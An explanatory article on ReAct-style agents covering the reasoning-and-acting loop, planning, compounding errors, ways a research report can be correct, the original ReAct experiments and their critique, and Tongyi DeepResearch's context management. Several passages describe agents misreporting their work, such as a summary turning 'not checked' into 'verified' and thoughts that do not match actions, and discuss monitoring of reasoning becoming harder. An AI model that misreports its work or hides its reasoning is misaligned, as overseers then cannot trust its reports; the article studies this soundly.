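# ReAct-style agents for multi-step analysis: planning, tool use and the reliability of their reports

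## How a reasoning-and-acting agent works, and what it means for its report to be correct

A ReAct-style agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It writes a short piece of reasoning, calls a tool such as a web search or a program that runs code, reads the result, and repeats until it writes a conclusion. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the pattern its name, which is short for "reasoning and acting". Agents of this kind now answer questions about company data, run experiments and draft scientific papers. Deep research systems, which use one or more agents, search the web and write long reports with citations. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that the people who act on these documents often never see the code, logs and intermediate files behind them. These readers need a way to tell whether a report is correct, and "correct"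 can mean several things.

### The loop

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. On its own it cannot open a web page or run a calculation, so the harness, the software around the model, does that for it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the routine inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* shortens this to "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Writers differ on whether "agent" includes the harness. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in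 *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, include it, while Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, distinguish the agent from the harness because the same model can finish longer tasks in a better harness.

Each pass through a ReAct loop has a thought (the text the model writes to itself), an action (the tool call) and an observation (what the tool returns). The full record of these is the trajectory. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, write the process down compactly. Let $q$ be the user's question, and let $\tau_i$, $a_i$ and $o_i$ be the thought, action and observation at step $i$. The history after step $t$ is

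$$H_t = (q, \tau_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, \tau_t, a_t, o_t),$$

and the model produces the next thought and the next action in turn:

$$\tau_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, a probability distribution over possible texts, and $\sim$ means "drawn from". The thought depends on everything so far, and the action depends on that history plus the thought. Only the observations come from outside the model. A mistaken thought at step 2 stays in the history with the real search results, and the model conditions on both when it writes step 3. The final report is also drawn from the model, so its sentences are not guaranteed to agree with the observations. A sentence is a hallucination if nothing the agent read or computed supports it.

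The history grows with every step, and it has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the window. According to Anthropic, recall becomes less accurate well before the window is full. The common remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the history and the run continues from the summary. $H_t$ then contains the model's own account of the earlier steps instead of the full record, and a detail missing from the summary cannot inform later steps unless the agent looks it up again. Wang and colleagues give an example of a summary that changes "not checked" to "verified".

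The model also determines when the run stops. In some designs it calls an explicit stop or finish action, and in Codex the loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. The harness may also limit the number of steps. A final message doesn't guarantee that the model gathered enough evidence.

### A small example

A user asks an agent whether sales per shop at Marlow Bakeries, an invented chain, rose between 2023 and 2025. The agent has three tools, which let it search, open a page, and run code.

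| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales and shop counts are needed for both years. The annual reports should have them. | Search for Marlow's annual reports | Links to the 2023 and 2025 reports |
| 2 | Start with 2023. | Open the 2023 report | Sales £66.0 million; 120 shops at year end |
| 3 | Now the same figures for 2025. | Open the 2025 report | Sales £87.0 million; 150 shops at year end |
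| 4 | Divide sales by shops for each year and compare. | Run the calculation | £550,000; £580,000; change +5.5% |
| 5 | This answers the question. | Finish | None |

The agent then writes: "Sales per shop rose 5.5%, from £550,000 in 2023 to £580,000 in 2025", and cites the two annual reports.

### Deciding step by step or planning first

The thought at step 1 contains the beginnings of a plan, but nothing required the agent to follow it. The agent chose each action after reading the previous result. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predefined plans from sequential ones. With a predefined plan, the agent writes the whole plan in advance and follows it without changes. With a sequential plan, it carries out one step at a time and revises the remaining steps in light of the result. A plain ReAct agent declares no plan, so any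 planning happens inside its thoughts. One can paste a written plan into its prompt, but the plan is only advice because the harness does not enforce it.

A predefined plan for Marlow would be short: fetch both reports, divide, and compare. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this approach saves computation and time because the model plans once instead of reasoning afresh at every step, and independent steps, such as fetching the two reports, can run at the same time. But if a footnote in the 2025 report shows that Marlow has started counting franchised shops, the plan has no step for handling it. A step-by-step agent that reads the footnote can look for a comparable count, but it must process the whole growing history at each call, and without an overall plan it can get stuck repeating itself.

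Chen and colleagues find that neither approach is always better. Committing to a plan early keeps a long task coherent but makes it more likely to fail when something unexpected happens, so the better choice depends largely on how predictable the environment is. Many systems combine the two approaches, and some of these use a separate model for planning. In a team of agents, an orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the final report.

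### How errors build up

Suppose the agent misreads 150 shops as 105 at step 3. The division then gives about £829,000 per shop in 2025 and a rise of 51%. The conclusion is badly wrong, even though the agent makes no further mistakes. This is error propagation, in which one step's mistake carries into later steps that rely on it.

Even a small chance of error at each step can make a long task likely to fail. If all $N$ steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole run succeeds with probability $p^N$. At 99% per step, a 5-step run succeeds about 95% of the time, and a 50-step run about 61% ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). At 95% per step, a 20-step run succeeds about 36% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts the AI researcher Yann LeCun's use of the same arithmetic for single tokens, in which an answer of $n$ tokens is right with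 probability $(1-e)^n$ if each token has an error chance of $e$.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) develops a more hopeful reading of the formula, in which a small gain in per-step accuracy makes much longer tasks feasible. The chance of success drops to one half after $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693, ten times as many, at 99.9%.

Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model", but it is little more than that, partly because errors are not independent. If an agent never errs on the easy half of its tasks and gets each step right 98% of the time on the hard half, its average is still 99% per step. Yet about 68% of its 50-step runs contain no errors, more than independent errors would give, because the errors are concentrated in the hard tasks. Dependence can also lower the success rate. *Beyond pass@1* (2026)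 describes agents that form a wrong hypothesis and then persist in it, in which case accuracy measured on short tasks overstates how well they do on long ones.

Not every step matters. A search that returns nothing useful delays Marlow's analyst slightly but doesn't change the answer. Whether an error counts also depends on how evaluators grade the run. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test built from long chains of software calls, checks the end of each chain and the earlier results that later ones depend on, so an error elsewhere doesn't necessarily count against the run.

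An agent can also repair its errors. If it computes a 51% rise, it may find the figure odd, reopen the 2025 report and correct the count. Wang and colleagues describe this with a toy model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Over 100 steps, only about 10% of runs avoid failure if contaminated runs never recover, but about 60% do if they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step. The parameters are illustrative, but the model shows how much a run's success can depend on catching mistakes after they happen. Some mistakes are much harder to catch than others. If the agent had misread 150 shops as 156, it would have computed a rise of 1.4%, a plausible figure that it would have no reason to check.

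### Five meanings of a correct report

A checker could ask at least five different questions about the agent's statement that sales per shop rose 5.5%, from £550,000 to £580,000.

1. Does the answer match a known one?
2. Does each cited source support the claim attached to it?
3. Is the claim true?
4. Does each number come from the computation that the report names?
5. Would another reasonable analysis reach the same conclusion?

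A report can pass any one of these and fail another.

Matching needs ground truth, an answer already known to be right. If a test's answer key has "yes, it rose", the agent passes, but so does the agent that misread the count as 156, since 1.4% is also a rise. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, point out that a correct response need not come from valid reasoning. A strict comparison of strings can also mark a good answer wrong, for example if the key has "£30,000" and the agent answers "5.5%". Answer keys also go out of date, and outside of tests there is usually no key, because the answer is not yet known.

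A sentence in a report is supported if the page it cites backs it up. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) divides the check into three parts: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether the page backs up the stated fact. A link to Marlow's 2024 annual report would pass the first two checks but could still fail the third. A common summary measure is citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. Because long reports contain so many claims, evaluators often use an LLM judge to check them. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's work, sometimes against a rubric (a list of specific criteria). *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes that a system can score well on support while citing the wrong sources, because support is measured only against the sources the agent chose to cite.

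Truth is separate from agreement with the source. Suppose Marlow later finds an accounting error and restates its 2025 sales as £81.0 million, or £540,000 per shop, which is a fall from 2023. The agent's sentence still matches the page it cites, but it is false. A true sentence can also cite a page that does not contain the fact. Checking whether a sentence is true requires evidence the agent did not read, such as the restated accounts.

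The fourth question concerns provenance, the record of which source, file or run a number came from. Suppose the agent ran a second calculation using only the 100 shops that traded throughout both years. Their combined sales rose 2.1%, from £62.0 million to £63.3 million. If the report then states that sales per shop across the whole chain rose 2.1%, it has taken a real number from the wrong calculation, an error called misattribution. A checker who searches the agent's files for "2.1" will find it and may accept the sentence, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues want readers to ask which run produced a number, not just whether it appears somewhere. They also caution that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for the logs. Published code is not enough either, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes it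 from the random seeds and execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a particular run. Tracing a number to its run does not show that the analysis was sound.

That leaves the choice of analysis. The agent divided sales by the number of shops at year end. But a shop that opens in December adds only one month of sales and still counts as a whole shop, so an analyst might well prefer the average number of shops over the year. Marlow began 2023 with 100 shops and ended it with 120, an average of 110. It began 2025 with 140 and ended with 150, an average of 145. On that basis, sales per shop were £600,000 in both years. Both methods are defensible, but a reader who sees only "rose 5.5%" can't tell that the conclusion depends on how the shops were counted. Rereading the sources and repeating the agent's division would turn up no error, so a checker has to redo the analysis with a different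 count to find this out.

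## The first ReAct experiments and the dispute over why they worked

In October 2022, Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google ran the first ReAct agent on PaLM-540B, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google has since retired. Its scores are no guide to what agents can do now. The experiments still matter because the researchers read a sample of the trajectories as well as scoring the answers, and because critics later disputed whether the written thoughts had contributed to the agent's performance.

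### Writing as a kind of action

An agent usually chooses from a fixed set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, such as the commands a game accepts. Yao and colleagues widened this set to

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. When the agent picks something from $\mathcal{L}$, it writes a thought. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. All it does is lengthen the history, so it can help only by improving what the model writes afterwards.

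An agent could write anything, so learning from scratch which thoughts are useful would be very hard. The researchers therefore used a model that already had a good command of language. They left its parameters unchanged and put a few worked examples in the prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting. Each example was a complete trajectory written by hand.

For factual questions, the agent had three actions. *Search* returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or a list of similar titles if the page didn't exist. *Lookup* returned the next sentence on the page containing a given string, like Ctrl+F in a browser. *Finish* submitted an answer. One of the handwritten examples asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. In the example, the agent searches for the orogeny, looks up "eastern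 sector", learns that it extends into the High Plains, and searches for those. That search returns an ambiguous page, so in its next thought the agent specifies the High Plains in the United States, whose page gives the range as 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The researchers made these tools weaker than the best search systems of the time so that the model would have to use reasoning to find the right page.

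### Scores on questions of fact

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require information from two or more Wikipedia passages. An answer counts toward its exact-match score only if it has the same wording as the answer key. In Fever, the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or has too little information to settle it. The researchers built the comparison prompts by deleting parts of the same examples. They removed the thoughts to get an agent that only acted, and removed the actions and observations to get a model that reasoned from memory, which is known as chain of thought.

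| Prompt | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | Fever, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, with fallback to sampled reasoning | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Sampled reasoning, with fallback to ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Adding thoughts to actions gained about two points on each test. But on HotpotQA, the agent with access to Wikipedia did slightly worse than the same model answering directly from memory. Looking things up helped more on Fever, where the truth of a claim can depend on one detail. One Fever claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The chain-of-thought response affirmed the 2010 date without checking it. The ReAct agent opened the film's Wikipedia page, found that it came out in 2007, and rejected the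 claim.

The best scores came from combining ReAct with chain-of-thought reasoning. In one combination, if the agent had not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA, or five on Fever, a majority vote among sampled chains of thought decided the answer. In the other, the model reasoned from memory first and turned to Wikipedia if no answer won at least half the votes. Most of the gain on HotpotQA came from the voting, which reached 33.4% without any tools. A drawback of falling back on the vote is that the answer rests on the model's memory, so a reader has no observation to check it against.

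### Two hundred trajectories, read by hand

To see how ReAct and chain of thought differed, the researchers took 50 right and 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each and labelled all 200 trajectories by hand.

| Label | ReAct (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Among right answers* | | |
| Correct reasoning and facts | 94 | 86 |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 6 | 14 |
| *Among wrong answers* | | |
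| Reasoning error | 47 | 16 |
| Search found nothing useful | 23 | – |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 0 | 56 |
| Right answer, but worded differently from the key | 29 | 28 |

Invented facts or reasoning accounted for more than half of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. The ReAct agent sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, a reasoning error that chain of thought did not make. The researchers suspected that their decoding method, which always took the most probable next token, was partly responsible. A search that returned nothing useful could also cause a run to fail, because the agent had difficulty reformulating its plan afterwards.

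ReAct trades flexibility for grounding. The agent must reason from what its tools return, which ties its facts to a source but leaves it stuck when the source is unhelpful. A model reasoning from memory can continue by supplying whatever facts it needs, whether or not they are true.

If the samples are representative, ReAct gave a right answer with sound support on 25.8% of questions (94% of 27.4%) and chain of thought did so on 25.3% (86% of 29.4%), which removes chain of thought's lead on HotpotQA. This estimate is rough, since the gap in unsupported right answers is three trajectories against seven, and chance could easily produce it. The difference in hallucination among wrong answers is much too large for chance to explain easily. Exact match also rejected many good answers. By the same arithmetic, each method gave a right answer in the wrong words on about one question in five, not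 far below the share marked correct. In another case, the answer key was out of date because a hotel had grown since the question was written, and only ReAct found its current size.

One answer that was marked correct shows why the trajectory is worth reading. The question was which board game came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. The agent searched for San Marco and found a district of Venice, and its search for About Time returned nothing. It then wrote that *About Time* is a 2013 film and concluded that *San Marco* came first, though neither search had found a board game. Checking the answer against the key would miss this error, but comparing the last thought with the two observations reveals it.

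### Games, shopping and fine-tuning

ReAct's largest gains came on tasks that require many actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, where an agent might have to find a knife, clean it and put it on a countertop. In 134 games, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the best acting-only prompt. BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, succeeded 37% of the time. In the knife game, the acting-only agent tried to clean the knife before going to the sink, and then kept repeating failed commands. The ReAct agent wrote down that it had the knife and needed to go to the sink next.

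The researchers also tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered. They restricted the thoughts to restating the goal and the current subgoal, leaving out reasoning about whether a subgoal was complete or where an object was likely to be. The best success rate fell from 71% to 53%. On WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for an agent that only acted and 59.6% for human experts.

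With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of the four basic methods on HotpotQA for the smaller models, which had 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, because a few examples were not enough to teach both reasoning and acting. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) these models on 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct had reached the right answer, and ReAct became the best of the four. The fine-tuned 8-billion model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. The researchers' explanation is that training on answers or chains of thought teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them invented, while training on trajectories teaches it to look facts up. But they selected the trajectories by their answers alone. If 6% rested on invented material, as in the hand-labelled sample, then about 180 of the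 3,000 trained the models to rely on invented material.

### The brittleness critique

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), at Arizona State University, questioned whether the thoughts were responsible for ReAct's performance. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, they tested newer models on ALFWorld, changing only the worked examples in the prompt. A later version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added an acting-only comparison, the WebShop benchmark and more models.

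Some variations changed the thoughts. One gathered all of an example's thoughts into a single plan at the start. Another replaced them with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. Other variations kept the thoughts but made the examples less like the task. The researchers swapped 36 names of objects and places for synonyms, so that a cabinet became a cupboard, or took both examples from a different type of task in the same house. The 2025 version gives these success rates, in per cent:

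| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms in the examples | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50 |
| Both examples from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The OpenAI models did better with a single plan at the start than with thoughts spread through the run, and GPT-4 did far better with no thoughts at all. In the last row, every model's success rate collapsed, even though the tasks share up to 80% of their actions. In a separate test, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed it putting one object somewhere and the task was to put two there. Verma and colleagues concluded that performance depended on how similar the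 examples were to the task, and that the models were imitating the examples more than reasoning.

The last row is good evidence that few-shot ReAct generalised poorly, but it doesn't explain the original result. Yao and colleagues made their acting-only prompts by deleting the thoughts from the same examples, so both prompts were equally similar to the task, and PaLM-540B still did much better with the thoughts. The critique also shows that this advantage did not carry over reliably to other models. Two of the four in the table did better with ReAct than with acting only, and two did worse.

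The evidence on whether the content of the thoughts mattered is also mixed. Placebo thoughts made little clear difference to the OpenAI models' scores, but they cut Claude Opus's score from 56.6% to 30%. GPT-4 and Claude Opus each played only 60 games, so each score has a margin of error of up to 13 points. Claude's drop is large enough to stand out from that noise, and it is consistent with the drop Yao and colleagues saw when they restricted PaLM's thoughts.

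Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that every thought can be moved to the start only because nothing in ALFWorld changes unless the agent changes it. Real analyses are often less predictable, as with the footnote in Marlow's report.

The extra tests provide limited evidence. On WebShop, no model scored above 8% under any prompt, with or without thoughts, so there was little room for a difference to appear. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld under every prompt because it wrote justifications before its commands and the harness could not parse the output. That formatting failure is not evidence about the model's ability to plan. Neither version of the critique tested HotpotQA or Fever, so the dispute does not affect the finding that tools reduced hallucination.

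### Agents that no longer need examples

Many current agents, including Codex, are given no worked examples to imitate, so the collapse in the table's last row can't recur in the same form. Their models learned to call tools during training, which for many agents included reinforcement learning. The 2022 fine-tuning experiment had already suggested that training could take the place of examples.

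A trained agent may still depend on similarity, but between the user's task and the tasks it trained on. The critique's experiments can't show whether it does, because they changed only the prompt. Their method still applies to trained agents, though. An agent that writes sensible thoughts and succeeds might have succeeded without them, and removing or changing the thoughts is the way to find out.

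*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with and without written reasoning before they acted. The agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. From time to time, a background event toggled a file's lock. The agent could see which file had changed but not whether it was now locked, and could work that out only by combining events from its history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one, compared with at most 2.3% with reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to under 5%.

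The content of the reasoning also mattered. On a set of saved decisions, Qwen3-8B's own reasoning cut violations from 49% of attempts to 6%. Filler dots of the same length left the rate at 47%. A correct table of every file's lock lowered it only to 32%, so the model needed to work out what to do as well as have the facts.

This result seems to contradict the placebo result for the OpenAI models, probably because the tasks differ. In ALFWorld, an agent that has just found the spray bottle it needs can pick it up without much thought, whereas in the file task the last observation is not enough to choose a safe command. A thought probably helps more when the model has more to work out between reading an observation and acting, as it often does in analysis. Both models tested on the file task are small and come from one developer, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier agents.

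### Whether the thoughts explain the actions

Yao and colleagues claimed that written thoughts improve scores. They also argued that ReAct makes agents more trustworthy, because people can tell which information came from the model and which came from outside, and can read the thoughts to understand the basis of a decision.

The claim about sources is well supported. The harness records each observation separately from the model's text, so a reader can see that no observation in the *San Marco* run mentioned a board game. The reader has to compare the two, though, because a thought that states an invented fact looks just like one that repeats a real observation.

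It is harder to settle whether the thoughts reveal the basis of a decision, but some evidence shows that they influence actions. In one ALFWorld game, the agent completed a task it had failed after a person deleted a hallucinated sentence from one thought and added hints to another. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this more systematically by swapping the reasoning between two histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it had its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 cases when given reasoning written for the history in which the file was unlocked. When they edited only the statements about the lock, the choice to move the file changed in just one case. The action seems to follow the plan that the reasoning arrives at, so a reader who checks only the stated facts could miss what the agent is about to do.

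At other times the action does not follow from the thought. In one chain of thought from 2022, a model compared the founding dates of Vanderbilt University (1873) and Emory University (1836), concluded that Vanderbilt came first, and then gave the correct answer, "Emory". In the critique's experiments, the game rejected the command that came right after 40% of GPT-3.5-Instruct's thoughts and about 80% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. In the same experiments, however, changing the reasoning text strongly shifted which action the model preferred.

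So a thought can affect an action without fully explaining it. A suspicious thought is useful evidence, but a sensible one doesn't prove that the agent acted for the reason it gave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends reading models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, alongside other safeguards, but warns that this method misses some cases and may stop working as models change. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If an agent writes no thought before a step, a reader can still check the action and its result.

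## Planning a long investigation: Tongyi DeepResearch and agents with a separate planner

The HotpotQA agents of 2022 had seven steps to find an answer before the harness fell back on a vote. An investigation on the open web can take more than a hundred steps, and the agent has to keep track of what it has found and what to do next throughout. Tongyi DeepResearch, which Alibaba released in September 2025, uses the plain ReAct loop for nearly all of this. Other teams have added a separate planner, a separate component to decide when to stop, or several agents, and some have compared their designs with a plain agent.

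### One model, one loop, five tools

*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025) describes an agent built on a fairly small model, which has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token. The model has five tools and no separate planner.

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Search | One or more queries | Google results |
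| Visit | Web addresses and what it hopes to learn there | A summary of the pages |
| Google Scholar | One or more queries | Academic publications and ordinary results |
| Python interpreter | Code | Whatever the code prints |
| File parser | Names of files the user uploaded | Their contents |

The Visit tool gives the agent a summary instead of the page itself. If an agent opened Marlow's 2025 report to learn "sales and shop count", the summary might well leave out a footnote about franchised shops.

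The team deliberately chose the plain loop, citing "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. By that argument, elaborate hand-built workflows will become obsolete as models improve. Some of these workflows may also differ less from the plain loop than they seem to. In *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026) programmed ReAct and an agent that breaks tasks into parts. The code for the two differed only marginally, and the main difference was in the prompt.

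Without a planner in the harness, the model has to learn to plan during training. The Tongyi team first trained it on synthetic examples of agents at work, including breaking down a question and choosing a first action. The team then fine-tuned the model on filtered trajectories from other open models. Next, during reinforcement learning, the model attempted whole tasks and received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the ground truth and 0 otherwise. Finally, the team averaged the parameters of several variants of the model.

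This reward did not depend on whether the rest of the report was sound. One training question asks what percentage a chemical bond lengthens by and which orbital interaction is responsible, but the stored answer contains only the interaction. An agent could therefore get the percentage wrong and still earn the full reward. The team lists making reports more faithful among its goals for future work.

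### From question to report

Another training question describes a military officer who governed a western territory in North America. His report on a mineral discovery led to a commemorative coin, and his mounted unit fought a neighbouring country in the same year. The unit later took a new name, joined a new division in the early 1920s, and changed places with another regiment in the 1930s. Which regiment was it? A run could go like this:

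| Step | Action | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for a coin marking a mineral discovery | An 1848 coin made of Californian gold, after a report by Colonel Richard Mason, the military governor |
| 2 | Search for Mason's unit | The First Regiment of Dragoons |
| 3 | Visit a history of the regiment | It fought in the Mexican War, became the 1st Cavalry Regiment in 1861 and later joined the 1st Cavalry Division |
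| 4 | Search for the exchange in the 1930s | The 12th Cavalry Regiment took its place |
| 5 | Write the report | The answer, with the chain of evidence behind it |

The agent could not have written the query for step 3 at the start because it didn't yet know the regiment's name. A real run would also turn up the wrong governors and coins, and some pages wouldn't load. The system prompt includes instructions to use diverse, credible sources and to give the final answer once the agent has enough information. In the team's tests, the agent could make up to 128 tool calls and had a context window of 128,000 tokens.

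Tongyi DeepResearch answered 43.4% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web. It scored 70.9% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 32.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines. These were strong results for such a small model in 2025, though OpenAI's own deep research agent scored 51.5% on BrowseComp, and newer agents have since scored well above both. All three tests grade a short answer, so the scores are weak evidence of the quality of the agent's reports. The BrowseComp score kept rising as the team allowed the agent more steps and a longer history.

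### When the history outgrows the window

A plain ReAct agent only adds to its history. If it makes 128 tool calls in a window of 128,000 tokens, it has an average of 1,000 tokens for each step's thought, tool call and result. One long result can use up many steps' share. The model also processes the whole history each time it acts. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 128), or about 8.3 million tokens, over the run. Storing earlier computations (caching) saves much of this computation, but failed searches and irrelevant pages still pile up beside the evidence, as Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *LongSeeker*.

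Tongyi DeepResearch has a second mode for this problem. At each step the model rewrites a compact state $S$, a running report on what it has learned so far. It then works from the question $q$, that state, and its latest action and observation:

$$(S_t, \tau_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, S_{t-1}, a_t, o_t).$$

In one pass, the model updates the state and produces its next thought and action. Later inputs omit the older steps, so their length doesn't depend on the length of the run. For Marlow, the state after step 3 might be a single line with sales and shop counts for 2023 and 2025.

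The model may drop a fact before its importance is clear. Repeated rewriting also gives every fact many chances to disappear. In a run of 100 steps, a fact from step 5 has to survive about 95 rewrites. If each rewrite preserves it with a probability of 99%, and the losses are independent, it has only a 38% chance of reaching the end. An agent will probably preserve facts that look important more reliably, but that doesn't protect a footnote whose importance emerges later.

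Compression can also separate a fact from its source. Lu and colleagues built an agent that edits its history only when it chooses to. It can summarise any run of steps, delete a step, abandon a line of search and note why, keep an exact excerpt, or leave the history unchanged. In one run whose edited history they print, the agent looks for a landlocked country where the literacy rate rose by 1.16% between 2014 and 2022 and where a chameleon named after the collector of its defining specimen lives. By step 16, the history contains an exact excerpt about Marshall's pygmy chameleon, but the literacy figures for Zimbabwe, 88.7% and 89.85%, survive only in the agent's summary of step 15, without a source. In its next thought, the agent attributes the figures to step 14, which it had deleted. It decides to verify them, but has to find a source again.

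Lu and colleagues prove that summarising alone could do everything the other operations do, because a summary can replace the whole history with any text. For the same reason, a summary can also replace a true record with a false one. Excerpts are safer because they copy text instead of generating it, so the researchers recommend them for numbers, names and quotations. Their agent nevertheless used excerpts and deletions less often than the other operations.

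The agent kept its history below 15,000 tokens even in runs of 300 steps, and scored 61.5% on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions. This score is well above the 43.4% of Tongyi DeepResearch's plain mode, but the two agents were trained differently, and Lu and colleagues allowed 300 tool calls and up to five fresh starts. In their fairer comparison, which used a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the same number of steps, selective editing beat both summarising the whole history and discarding it.

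Another remedy is to keep the original text of the agent's history after summarising it. In *ACM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave an agent one tool that summarises its history and saves the full text to disk, and another that answers questions about the saved text. They compared this design with others on two search tests and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, using the same 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, throughout.

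| How the agent treats its history | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | DeepSearchQA (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything (ReAct) | 57.0 | 36.7 | 48.9 |
| Summarises and discards (two methods) | 60.8–61.4 | 37.1–38.0 | 47.5–48.0 |
| Summarises and saves the originals | 63.5 | 40.5 | 50.8 |
| The same, after further training | 72.7 | 42.5 | 53.0 |

Discarding the originals helped a little with search and slightly hurt coding, where an exact line from an earlier file may matter. Saving them did better on all three tests. The gains without training are small, though, and the BrowseComp-Plus figures rest on only 150 questions. Training greatly improved results on BrowseComp-Plus, which supplied some of the training questions, but added only two points on DeepSearchQA, which supplied none.

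Li, Ming and colleagues call their method lossless, and the files on disk do preserve the full text. But the agent can still miss information, because it has to realise that it needs something from a file, and a language model then reads the file and reports back. The saved text is more useful than the summaries for checking the final report, because it shows what the agent read before condensing it.

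### Three ways to plan

Managing the history preserves what the agent has learned, but the agent must still choose what to do next. Suppose the user now wants to compare sales per shop at Marlow and nine competitors. A plain agent would look up one chain at a time. A plan-first design would first list the ten chains, the figures to collect and the calculation to run. An orchestrator would give each chain to a different agent and run the agents in parallel.

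The bakery question suits all three approaches because what an agent finds about one bakery chain doesn't affect where to look for another. The cavalry question suits only the plain agent. Each clue depends on the one before it, so a plan written in advance could include little more than "identify the officer, then follow his unit", and parallel agents would have to wait for one another.

Planners often change their plans. In the two comparisons below, the planner gives the executor one small goal at a time and may revise the plan when the executor reports back. These experiments test whether separating planning from execution helps, not how an agent performs when it must follow a fixed plan.

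### Does a separate planner help?

Molinari and Ciravegna (2026), in *Reason-Plan-ReAct*, argue for separating planning from execution because a plain agent has to pursue its overall goal while its history fills with database output and failed commands. In their design, the planner sends a question such as "what is the mean price?" to a ReAct executor, which does the work and returns only the result, so the planner never sees the failed commands. If a tool's output is too long, the executor receives a preview and keeps the rest in a variable that it can analyse with code.

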